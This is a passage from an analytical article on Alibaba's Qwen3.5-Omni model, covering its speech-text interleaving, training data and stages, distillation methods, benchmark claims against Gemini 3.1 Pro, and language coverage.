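A poor estimate might do little harm after the first moments of an answer, because the text soon gets well ahead of the speech. With one conversation running, the Plus variant's Thinker generates about 57 text tokens per second and its Talker about 67 frames per second. At three frames per text token, the Talker needs only about 22 text tokens per second.

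### Evidence for ARIA

The Qwen team says that ARIA makes speech more stable and natural, but the technical report includes no ablation to test this. The team could, for example, train two Talkers that differ only in how they combine text and speech, and compare how many errors each makes. The report also has no separate test of how well the model reads numbers.

Plus makes slightly fewer errors than Qwen3-Omni when reading English sentences aloud, 1.26% against 1.39%. But Plus is also a much larger model with a different architecture, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to ARIA.

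*Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024) offers some evidence that token order matters. It compares word error rates for different sizes of text and speech chunks, and proposes measuring how many future words the model has received when it speaks a given word. The Qwen team could report the same measurement for ARIA, which would show how far ahead of the speech the Talker receives text in practice.

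Alibaba's tests of the newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash suggest that ARIA is not enough to make speech stable. In Alibaba's in-house test of long speech in cloned voices, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had an error rate of 19.25% in Chinese and 4.52% in English, while the newer model's rates were 1.74% and 1.59%. Both models use ARIA, so unless Alibaba changed it without saying so, the improvement came from something else, perhaps the newer model's revised training. On an in-house pronunciation test, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 61.3%, the lowest of six systems. Mispronunciation is one of the faults ARIA was meant to reduce, though a Talker without ARIA might have done even worse.

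Later publications have not filled the gaps. *Qwen3.8-Omni* says that ARIA lets speech continue from partial text, but it includes no ablation and does not explain how the Talker obtains the ratio. In *XBot-Omni*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a Talker modelled on Qwen3.5-Omni's. Their description of its architecture covers the main network and the module for the residual layers but does not mention ARIA.

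Chen worked out how Alibaba had encoded Qwen3-Omni's training recordings by testing which version of the codes had the highest probability under the Talker. If outside researchers had Qwen3.5-Omni's weights, they could in principle use the same method to find out which orders of text and speech its Talker learned, and whether it follows the rule when the final ratio isn't available to it.

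## Training data and training stages

Alibaba gives three figures for the amount of recorded material used to train Qwen3.5-Omni. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* shows that they refer to different parts of the training.

| Amount | Material | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million hours | Audio with transcripts | AuT, the audio encoder, on its own |
| More than 100 million hours | "Audio-visual" material | Thinker, in pretraining |
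| More than 20 million hours | Multilingual speech | Talker |

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next token. Post-training then shapes how it answers. The largest of the three sets of recordings would take about 11,400 years to play. The Qwen team does not say whether the sets overlap, so their total of 160 million hours could count some recordings twice.

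### Transcripts written by another model

The speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR generated the transcripts as pseudo-labels (machine-made labels), because 40 million hours of audio was too much to transcribe by hand. The ratio of Chinese to English to all other languages is 3.5 : 3.5 : 3, or about 14, 14 and 12 million hours. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the previous encoder was trained on 20 million hours, a tenth of which was transcribed speech in languages other than Chinese and English. Training data in those languages therefore grew about sixfold. Another tenth of the old data was audio-understanding tasks, which the team doesn't mention for the new encoder.

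A chain of models produced the transcripts. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team built Qwen3-ASR on Qwen3-Omni, and that the recogniser's encoder was trained on about 40 million hours of pseudo-labelled speech. If the recogniser consistently misspells a name, the new encoder learns the misspelling as correct.

Qwen3-ASR also officially supports only 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects, while Alibaba lists 74 languages and 39 dialects for Qwen3.5-Omni. Qwen3.5-Omni probably learned to recognise the other 40 or more languages from data in later training stages, which the team does not describe.

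### Three stages of pretraining

In the first stage, the team connected the two encoders to a Qwen3.5 language model and kept the language model's parameters fixed. It trained each encoder separately, starting with its adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and then training the encoder itself. The team had trained encoder and adapter together for Qwen2.5-Omni but stopped doing so with Qwen3-Omni, because it was concerned that an encoder might learn to compensate for the fixed language model's limitations and become worse at perception.

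The second stage accounts for most of the disclosed data. The team unfroze all the parameters and trained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, four times as long as at the same stage of Qwen3-Omni. The data divide as follows, in trillions of tokens:

| Type of data | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni | Share in Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.57 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Audio | 0.77 | 1.99 | 46% |
| Images | 0.82 | 0.95 | 22% |
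| Video without sound | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Video with sound | 0.05 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Total | 2.26 | 4.29 | |

The team rounds the new total to "approximately 4 trillion" tokens, but the parts add up to 4.29 trillion. Qwen3.5 had already been pretrained on text and pictures before this. Alibaba Cloud has not published the size of that earlier run, but it says the training system scales to "tens of trillions of tokens". The language model had therefore already acquired most of its knowledge from text, and the 0.92 trillion text tokens probably served in part to keep it from losing that knowledge.

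In the third stage, the team raised the maximum length to 262,144 tokens, the size of the finished model's context window, and increased the proportion of long recordings and videos. It reports "significant improvements" in understanding long inputs but doesn't give scores or the number of tokens used.

### Checking the 100 million hours

At 6.25 tokens per second, 1.99 trillion audio tokens correspond to about 88 million hours of sound, which is the same order of magnitude as the advertised figure. An exact match is unlikely, because the token count may include text that accompanied the recordings and leaves out the first and third stages. The same calculation for Qwen3-Omni, at 12.5 tokens per second, gives 17 million hours. The hours of sound therefore grew about fivefold between the two models, while the number of audio tokens grew 2.6-fold.

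The term "audio-visual" is misleading, because almost all of the 100 million hours must be sound without pictures, unless the team used far more video in the stages for which it gives no amounts. The 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound would cover only 13 million hours even if they all represented sound, and most of them represent pictures. Alibaba's API uses about 50 picture tokens per second for an hour-long video, in addition to 6.25 for sound. At that rate, the 0.29 trillion tokens would cover about 1.4 million hours.

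### Specialist teachers

The Thinker's post-training begins with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output. The team first trained a set of teachers, each for one domain, such as reasoning, vision, audio or coding. Each teacher went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good answers. The teachers then generated training data in their domains, and a single student learned from all of it. Because coding was one of the domains, only the step from speech and video to code could have emerged without targeted training.

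The team writes that it fine-tuned every teacher from the Qwen3.5 base model. That model can't process sound, so the team must have either added an audio encoder for the audio teacher or started from a different version. The paper does not say which.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also trains specialists before combining them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the student writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists' predictions differ from its own. Qwen's student instead learns from answers that the teachers have already written. Qwen's method is simpler because it requires only the text of those answers, but the student gets no guidance on mistakes that the teachers never make.

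### Two meanings of on-policy distillation

The gap between answers to spoken and typed questions remained after this first stage. To address it, the team used a stage it calls on-policy distillation, though other researchers generally use that term for a different procedure.

A policy is a model's way of choosing its next step, and training is on-policy if the model learns from its own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Learning from a teacher's finished answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and finding out only whether you won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of your moves.

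In the usual procedure, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. The penalty for a token is

log p(student) − log p(teacher),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give that token. The average over the student's own answers is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree everywhere.

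Suppose a student model is given the spoken question "Why does my washing machine rattle?" and begins its answer with "The machine is leaking", assigning "leaking" a probability of 0.4. The teacher, given the typed question and the same preceding words, assigns "leaking" a probability of only 0.01. The penalty applies to "leaking", the word where the answer went wrong, and equals the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.01, or about 3.7.

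The Qwen team describes using questions that exist in both spoken and written form. It generates an answer to the written version, then trains the model to give that answer when it hears the question. The model learns a good answer but receives no feedback on the one it would have given, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) counts distillation as on-policy only if the current student produced the text on which it receives guidance, under the conditions in which it is learning. By that strict definition, this method is off-policy. The Qwen team may call the answers on-policy because the model wrote them itself, although it was answering typed questions. The team's description may also leave out steps. For Qwen3-Omni, the team used the usual method, in which larger Qwen3 models graded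 the student's own answers.

Using the model's own answers can help preserve its existing skills. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on new documents, it mixed in ordinary chat answers to preserve the model's conversational skills. Answers from the model itself worked better than answers from a version four times as large.

### Does the difference matter?

A study of Qwen3-Omni, the previous model, suggests that the training method can greatly affect how well a model answers spoken questions. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, compared Qwen3-Omni's answers to spoken questions with those of its text-only counterpart on three benchmarks, and found that Qwen3-Omni scored 11.29% lower on average. They then trained it in several ways on about 28,000 questions in both spoken and written form. The gap shrank to 3.43% when Qwen3-Omni wrote the answers and the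 text-only model graded each token, but grew to 19.62% when Qwen3-Omni imitated finished answers from the text-only model.

Imitation also damaged the model's understanding of sound. On MMAR, a test with 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, its score fell from 71.3% to 59.9% after imitation, but only to 69.3% after the on-policy method. This may be partly because typed questions carry no tone of voice, so a model that learns from many answers to them might pay less attention to tone. Qwen3.5-Omni's method could have the same effect, and the team doesn't say whether it checked.

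These results don't show that the Qwen team's procedure failed. In the experiment, a separate model wrote the finished answers, whereas Qwen3.5-Omni probably learned from its own answers, and Alibaba had access to far more data than the 232 hours of speech that Cao and colleagues used. *CORD* (2026) is closer to Qwen's approach because the same model is the teacher when it reads a question and the student when it hears it. But in CORD the student writes the answers, as in the usual method, and the gap between speech and text almost disappeared on several tasks.

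The Qwen team publishes no scores from before and after its own stage, but it suggests that this stage and the next improved the model's ability to follow instructions. IFBench, which tests this ability, is the only text benchmark on which Plus leads the related model without audio. The lead is only 1.5 points and the models differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence that either stage helped.

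### Reinforcement learning on long conversations

The Thinker's last training stage addresses faults that appear over several turns. The model sometimes switched languages without being asked, changed its persona, or stopped following earlier instructions. The team built multi-turn conversations and rewarded the model for avoiding these faults. The team does not say how it calculated the rewards, how long the conversations were, or how much the faults decreased.

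For Qwen3-Omni, the team used fixed rules to score answers in mathematics and coding, and other Qwen models to judge answers to questions with no single correct solution. It may have used similar judges for Qwen3.5-Omni, since a change of persona is harder to detect with a rule than a change of language.

### The Talker's four stages

The Talker went through its own training:

1. In the general stage, it learned from the 20 million hours of speech, along with the context in which the speech occurred. The tasks included speaking according to instructions, so that the Talker would learn more than how to read text aloud.
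2. In the long-context stage, the team sorted the data by quality and continued training on the best part. It wanted to reduce hallucinations, here faults in the speech that the Talker had picked up from noisy recordings. It also used Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, a model that writes descriptions of sounds, and extended the Talker's context to 64,000 tokens.
3. In the reinforcement learning stage, the team used two methods, DPO and GSPO, to bring the speech closer to what listeners prefer.
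4. In the final stage, a small amount of further training taught the Talker to reproduce particular speakers' voices.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Here, people judged which speech sample in each pair was better. The team lists DPO under reinforcement learning, although strictly speaking it is an alternative to reinforcement learning.

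GSPO is a reinforcement learning method developed by the Qwen team. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the method compares several complete outputs for the same prompt and limits how far each update can go based on the probability of the whole output rather than of each token. This makes training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models, where a small update can send the same token to different experts. The team combined GSPO with rule-based rewards for speech but does not state the rules, which might, for example, reward a low word error rate.

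### What Alibaba has not disclosed

The technical report does not say where any of the recordings came from, what rights the team had to use them, or whether the people speaking had agreed. Consent is particularly important for the Talker, which learned to produce human voices. The team mentions a "dedicated curation pipeline" for the Talker's data but gives no criteria, and it does not explain how it filtered the Thinker's data. Alibaba Cloud likewise mentioned "stricter filtering" for the underlying Qwen3.5 model without giving details.

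Such secrecy is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. They were least open about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which limits what outsiders can conclude from Qwen3.5-Omni's benchmark scores.

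Alibaba has not published how much computing power it used for training either. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. If Plus activates 17 billion parameters per token, like the open Qwen3.5 model, the 4.29 trillion tokens of the second stage took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations. The total is higher because this estimate leaves out the other stages, the Talker, AuT and the original training of Qwen3.5. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ operations for the 2024 edition of the index, but Wan and colleagues note that it no longer did so in 2025.

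## What the claim of 215 best results amounts to against Gemini 3.1 Pro

The Qwen team claims that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus achieved the best results so far on 215 "subtasks and benchmarks". A benchmark can contain thousands of questions, while a subtask can be as narrow as transcribing a single language. The Decoder listed how many results fall into each category, and the scores in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* suggest which tests the team counted.

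| Category | Results counted | Probable contents |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-visual benchmarks | 3 | DailyOmni, Qualcomm IVD, Omni-Cloze |
| Audio benchmarks | 5 | MMAU, MMSU, RUL-MuchoMusic, SongFormBench, VoiceBench |
| Speech recognition benchmarks | 8 | All eight in the technical report |
| Translation tasks, one per language pair and direction | 156 | Fleurs |
| Recognition tasks, one per language | 43 | Fleurs |

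The per-language results in the last two rows make up 199 of the 215, or 93%. They appear to come from one dataset, Fleurs, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud in many languages. Fleurs as a whole is also one of the eight recognition benchmarks, so the team seems to have counted it twice. Only the eight results in the first two rows measure whether the model understands what it hears and sees, rather than whether it can transcribe or translate.

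The figure of 215 also seems to include only wins. The team ran eight audio-visual benchmarks, and Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on three, which matches the three in the count. The count also includes 43 of the 60 Fleurs languages used for recognition, and 156 translation results. The translation tests used 59 languages, each paired with English and Chinese, which makes 230 tasks if every direction counts separately. If Plus lost the rest, it led on 199 of the 290 recognition and translation tasks, or about 69%. That is a good record against a strong competitor, but the team did not publish the total or the individual scores.

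The published tables for these categories compare Plus with only one outside model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they can show that Plus beats Gemini but not that it has the best result of any model.

### Video with sound

In its abstract, the team claims that Plus beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on important audio tests but only matches it on understanding video with sound. The Decoder reported this claim correctly in its article, but wrote in its caption under the launch chart that Plus led or matched Gemini on every test. The chart shows Plus 2.7 points behind on one test and 0.6 behind on another.

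The technical report has scores for all eight audio-visual tests. The example questions below show the kind of task but do not come from the tests.

| Test | Task | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | Connect sounds and images in short everyday clips | What is the woman holding when the doorbell rings? | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| WorldSense | Interpret real-world videos | Why does the audience start to laugh? | 65.5 | 62.8 |
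| AVUT | Answer questions that depend on the soundtrack | What is on screen when the narrator mentions the price? | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | Work out who says what, and when | Who speaks right after the man in the red scarf? | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| VideoMME with audio | Understand short and long videos | How many dishes does the cook prepare? | 89.0 | 83.7 |
| Qualcomm IVD | Answer a person who speaks to the camera | How many fingers am I holding up? | 66.2 | 68.5 |
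| Omni-Cloze | Describe a clip in enough detail to fill gaps in a text about it | The man shuts the ___ while a ___ barks. | 57.2 | 64.8 |
| OmniGAIA | Use tools such as web search to answer a question about a recording | In what year did the bridge behind the reporter open? | 68.9 | 57.2 |

Plus leads on three of the eight tests and trails on five. The launch chart omitted AV-SpeakerBench, VideoMME and OmniGAIA, where Plus has its three largest deficits. Without them, Plus averages 73.1 and Gemini 71.4, but across all eight tests Gemini is ahead by 73.8 to 72.2. These averages are crude because the tests are so different.

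The team published the missing scores in April, but its commentary on them is selective. It describes the 2.3-point lead on Qualcomm IVD as a "substantial margin". It cites Plus's 57.2% on OmniGAIA as a sign of better tool use without mentioning that Gemini scored 68.9%. It does not discuss WorldSense, AV-SpeakerBench or VideoMME.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. DailyOmni has 1,197 questions, according to *SleuthVLM* (2026), a paper about a video question-answering system, so a lead of 1.9 points is about 23 questions. If the two models' answers were statistically independent, the standard error of the difference (how much it typically varies by chance) would be about 1.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The 5.3-point deficit on VideoMME, which has 2,700 questions, is more than five times its standard error.

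VideoMME, however, is mostly a test of vision. *OmniCompass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a benchmark whose answers depend on the picture and not on the sound. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 81.9 without the soundtrack and 83.7 with it. Gemini's lead on VideoMME probably reflects its vision more than its ability to combine sight and hearing.

Alibaba's later scores for Plus also indicate how uncertain these comparisons are. *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the September report on the newer model, lists Plus at 65.6 on Qualcomm IVD instead of 68.5, and at 85.9 on AVUT instead of 85.0. Either change would reverse the result against Gemini 3.1 Pro's April score, with Plus now losing on Qualcomm IVD and winning on AVUT. The team did not retest Gemini 3.1 Pro or explain the changes. A different prompt might be enough to cause them. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation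 Model Evaluation* (2026) shows with an earlier Qwen model that the wording of a prompt can change the format of an answer, and that the format can change the score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro normally reasons at length before it answers, while Plus answers directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, lists Plus as a non-reasoning model in its profile *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus*. Plus therefore comes close to Gemini on several tests without extended reasoning, which often improves accuracy.

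### Sound without pictures

The team has a better case for its claim about audio. Plus leads on every benchmark average for recognition and translation in the technical report. The other audio scores are as follows.

| Test | Subject | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Speech, music and other sounds | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| MMAR | Reasoning about speech, music and other sounds | 83.7 | 80.0 |
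| MMSU | Understanding spoken language | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic | Music | 59.6 | 72.4 |
| SongFormBench, HarmonixSet | Labelling the parts of a song | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SongFormBench, Chinese | Labelling the parts of a song | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| VoiceBench | Answering spoken requests | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| URO-Bench-pro, understanding | Spoken dialogue | 69.1 | 66.3 |
| URO-Bench-pro, reasoning | Spoken dialogue | 84.0 | 86.3 |
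| URO-Bench-pro, oral conversation | Spoken dialogue | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| SpeechRole | Playing a character | 124.2 | 123.5 |
| WildSpeech-Bench | Realistic spoken requests | 76.3 | 75.4 |

Music is Plus's clearest strength. On RUL-MuchoMusic, a set of questions about pieces of music, such as which instrument carries the melody, Plus leads by 12.8 points. In SongFormBench, a model divides songs into parts such as verse and chorus, and is scored on how accurately it labels the parts and places the boundaries between them. On the HarmonixSet songs, Plus scores 72.9 and Gemini 46.8 when a boundary must be within half a second of the right place, and 85.3 and 77.9 when it must be within three seconds. Gemini evidently finds many of the same boundaries but times them less precisely.

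On general audio understanding, the models are much closer. Plus leads by 1.1 points on MMAU and 1.5 on MMSU, and trails by 3.7 on MMAR. The team calls the two small leads "superior performance" and the larger deficit "comparable results". In dialogue, Plus has a clear lead on VoiceBench, but the other tests are split. The team reasonably says Plus "matches" Gemini on these.

Flash shares only part of this advantage. It leads Gemini on both sets of songs in SongFormBench (80.6 to 75.6 and 86.7 to 78.1) and on most of the speech recognition benchmarks, and is about level with it on RUL-MuchoMusic. But it scores 72.2 on MMSU and 74.0 on MMAR, more than nine points behind Gemini on both. On video with sound, it clearly beats Gemini only on Omni-Cloze. On OmniGAIA it scores 33.9, less than half of Gemini's 68.9.

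### Text, images and silent video

The team says Qwen3.5-Omni handles text and images "without degradation" compared with Qwen models of the same size. It bases this on comparing the Plus version with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, the related model without audio.

Plus trails the other model slightly on almost every text benchmark, so "without degradation" is too strong. But Plus averages 74.4 and the other model 75.7, a difference few users would notice.

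The five-point loss on long documents comes from AA-LCR, where Plus scores 57.0 and the other model 62.0. Among the vision tests, Plus trails by the most percentage points on MMLongBench-Doc, which also tests long documents, with 57.5 against 59.7. But the difference is only 0.6 points on LongBench v2, another test with long texts, so long documents may not be a particular weakness. Plus also trails by 2.8 points on both IMOAnswerBench, a test of olympiad mathematics, and BFCL-V4, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

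The results for vision are more favourable. On the 24 tests with still images, Plus scores lower on 15, higher on eight and the same on one. Most of these differences are around a point or less, and the largest is a lead of five points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. On the six video tests, Plus is ahead every time:

| Video test | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Plus |
|---|---|---|
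| VideoMME without subtitles | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| MLVU | 85.1 | 86.8 |
| MVBench | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| LVBench | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| MMVU | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| MME-VideoOCR | 74.2 | 77.0 |

The team suggests that training on video and audio together made the model better at video, which is plausible because a soundtrack can help a model learn what a picture shows. But Plus also trained on more video than the language model it started from, and the extra footage might have helped even without sound. The team could have distinguished between these explanations by training another model on the same videos without sound.

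It did not compare Flash with a model of Flash's size. Flash averages about ten points less than Plus on the text tests, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much of the gap comes from its size and how much from the addition of audio.

### Tests by other researchers

Several research groups ran the Qwen3.5-Omni models themselves, and most found a larger gap to Gemini than Alibaba had. An outside paper that lists a score for Plus may not have measured it, however. *SleuthVLM*, for example, takes its results for closed models from Alibaba's September report.

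In *EvaOmni*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) worry that models could do well on existing tests without combining sound and picture. On WorldSense, their test models could answer 14.4% of the questions from the text alone, 14.2% from the sound and 15.7% from the picture. They caution that these shares depend on the models they used. For their own test, experts wrote 1,027 questions about 392 recent videos and revised any that a model could answer from one source alone. Recent videos are less likely to have been in a model's training data.

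A model has to choose an answer and state which stretches of sound and picture support it. Hu and colleagues calculate two scores, both zero if the answer is wrong. The coverage score is the share of the experts' stretches that the model's stretches overlap at all. The stricter bottleneck score measures how closely the timings match. If the experts mark seconds 10 to 20 and the model gives 15 to 25, the two stretches overlap for 5 seconds and together span 15, which gives one third. The model gets the lower of its results for sound and picture.

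| Model | Correct answers (%) | Coverage score | Bottleneck score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 37.7 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 49.0 | 36.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 40.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 63.7 | 29.8 |
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |

Plus is 23 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in accuracy and about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. The gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is 17 points on the easiest questions, such as which object made a sound, and 34 on those that require several steps of reasoning or evidence from different moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons before it answers, which may help with the harder questions but can't fully explain the gap, because the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, the previous model, did no better on this test than the version that answers directly.

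The test conditions may also have contributed to the gap. Hu and colleagues gave the models one frame per second, with the longer side only 480 pixels, and required timestamps along with the answer. A model that handles this format badly could lose points on questions it could otherwise answer. Still, the conditions were the same for all the models, and a gap of 23 points is hard to reconcile with the claim that Plus matches Gemini in audio-visual understanding.

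On OmniCompass's audio-visual track, however, Plus scored 44.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.9. Liu and colleagues used 240 videos from films, television series, variety shows and news programmes, and wrote three kinds of task for each. The model has to say when something happens (such as a particular basketball player completing a dunk), draw a box around where it happens, and answer a question about it. Two of the three tasks measure how precisely a model can locate things, so Plus could lead overall without being better at answering questions. The result still shows that Gemini's advantage depends on the task.

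*OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as live assistants. In a typical task, a user making coffee asks aloud what the next step is, and the model has to answer from the video so far. Plus scored 51.6 out of 100, while Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.4. The open-weight Qwen3-Omni scored 51.2, so Plus hardly improved on it by this measure. Gemini may have had a small advantage, because the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to check their reference answers. When it gave a correct answer that differed from theirs, they added it to the list of acceptable answers.

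*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Flash but no other version of Qwen3.5-Omni. The test uses 1,000 generated videos in which people may or may not be asking the assistant for help. In one, a student points to a wet watercolour and asks what to do next, shortly after the teacher has told the class to keep the board tilted. A good answer has to respect that instruction and ignore a classmate's remark about the rain. Flash scored 34.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.9. Flash's predecessor, the open version of Qwen3-Omni that answers directly, scored 35.7. Some of the researchers work for Tencent, a competitor of Alibaba, but they tested models from Tencent's rivals in several countries by the same rules.

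### What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, so it doesn't measure how well a model understands audio or video with sound. In early April, Plus scored 38.6, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data. The median for non-reasoning models at a similar price was 22. By late October, Artificial Analysis estimated Plus's score at 20, with a median of 17 for similar models.

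Artificial Analysis changes the contents of its index as models improve, so the drop from 38.6 to 20 doesn't mean that the model became worse. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as an average of ten benchmarks, with a top score of 51 at the time. The company's *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* uses version 4.1.1, which has nine evaluations and a top score of 63. The April score most likely belongs to version 4.0 and the October score to a later one. A fair comparison with Gemini requires scores from the same version, but by December the company's page for Plus no longer showed an index score.

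The individual tests are more useful, because some of them also appear in Alibaba's report:

| Test | Alibaba's score for Plus | Artificial Analysis's score for Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 83.9 | 82.6 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 57.0 | 52.7 |

The science score comes from Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* (2026), because Dataconomy misprinted it as 826%. Alibaba's figures are higher on all three tests, but two differ by less than 1.5 points, which is normal when different people run the same test. The larger difference is on AA-LCR, where Plus also did worst compared with the model without audio.

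### Against newer Gemini models

Google has released several models since Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Plus has fallen further behind on video. In EvaOmni, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, 30 points more than Plus. Gemini 4 Argon scored 61.4%, which is lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro but 12 points higher than Plus.

Alibaba's own figures agree on the direction. In its September report, the Qwen team compared Plus with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line. Of the 18 tests of audio-visual skill, not counting the separate ones for agents, Plus leads on four. It keeps small leads on DailyOmni (85.1 to 84.0) and Omni-Cloze (64.2 to 60.9) but loses on the other tests from the original comparison that the team repeated:

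| Test | Plus | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm IVD | 65.6 | 69.1 |
| AVUT | 85.9 | 88.0 |
| WorldSense | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | 71.1 | 83.9 |
| OmniGAIA | 57.2 | 78.6 |

The gaps are even larger on some tests that the team had not used in April. On Video-MME-v2, a successor to VideoMME, Plus scores 47.9 and Gemini 71.0. On LVOmniBench, which has videos of 10 to 90 minutes, Plus scores 53.2 and Gemini 70.7.

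Plus has stayed more competitive on sound. It leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 71.6 to 53.7 on RUL-MuchoMusic and by 64.2 to 39.7 on SpotSoundBench, which tests whether a model can find a particular sound in a recording. It also leads by five points on MMAU, while the two are nearly level on VoiceBench and MMSU. Gemini reasons better about long recordings, although Plus can take in ten hours of sound. On LongAudioSpan, a test of reasoning over long audio, Plus answers 74.4% of the questions correctly and Gemini 79.3%. When answers are graded against a detailed list of criteria, the scores fall to 49.8 for Plus and 65.5 for Gemini.

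## How many languages it understands and speaks, and how well

Alibaba says that Qwen3.5-Omni understands speech in 113 languages and dialects and speaks 36. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists them for the Plus variant:

| Ability | Languages | Chinese dialects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | 74 | 39 | 113 |
| Speaking | 29 | 7 | 36 |

The 74 input languages include all 29 output languages. In most of the other 45, such as Greek, Romanian and Ukrainian, a user can ask a question aloud but can only get a written answer or one spoken in another language.

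The report's abstract describes speech generation "across 10 languages", which contradicts the list in the report. Qwen3-Omni could speak 10 languages, so the phrase is probably left over from an older text.

### What the counts include

The team's count of 74 languages and 39 dialects is generous. Cantonese appears once among the languages and twice among the dialects, as Guangdong Cantonese and Hong Kong Cantonese. Nine Chinese provinces appear alongside their capitals, for example Hubei and Wuhan. Norwegian counts as two languages, Bokmål and Nynorsk, although these are written standards, not spoken ones. The list isn't wrong, since local speech can differ a good deal within a province, but a stricter count would be lower.

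The team does not say how well the model must recognise a language before it counts as supported. It published recognition scores for 60 languages, but not for 15 of the 74 supported ones: Basque, Esperanto, Georgian, Interlingua, Lingala, Lithuanian, Maltese, Maori, Mongolian, Nynorsk, Oriya, Serbian, Tamil, Telugu and Uyghur. It also tested Gujarati, which is not on the list of supported languages. Alibaba's separate live-translation service covers the same 60 languages that the team tested, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview*. Most of the 39 dialects have no individual score, and the seven dialects that the model speaks have none at all.

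Alibaba's documents also differ on the number of spoken dialects. Alibaba Cloud's *Speech-to-speech models*, updated in April 2026, lists eight instead of seven. The extra one is Shanghainese, which the company's current documentation marks as unsupported for speech output.

Qwen3.5-Omni recognises about four times as many spoken languages as its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, and speaks roughly three times as many. The Decoder reported a larger increase in speech recognition, from 11 languages and eight Chinese dialects to 74 languages and 39 dialects. But the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists 19 languages for speech input and 10 for output. The Decoder's figures of 11 and eight match those Alibaba Cloud gives for the speech output of Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the hosted version, which added Thai to the original ten. The Decoder seems to have compared the languages the old model could speak with those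 the new one can understand.

### Recognition in 60 languages

The broadest test uses Fleurs, a set of recordings of sentences read aloud. These are easier to recognise than conversation, where speakers hesitate and interrupt each other. The figures below are error rates in percent. The team counts wrong words for most languages and wrong characters for some, so the averages mix the two. GPT-4o-Transcribe is a speech recogniser from OpenAI.

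| Language | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Cantonese | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
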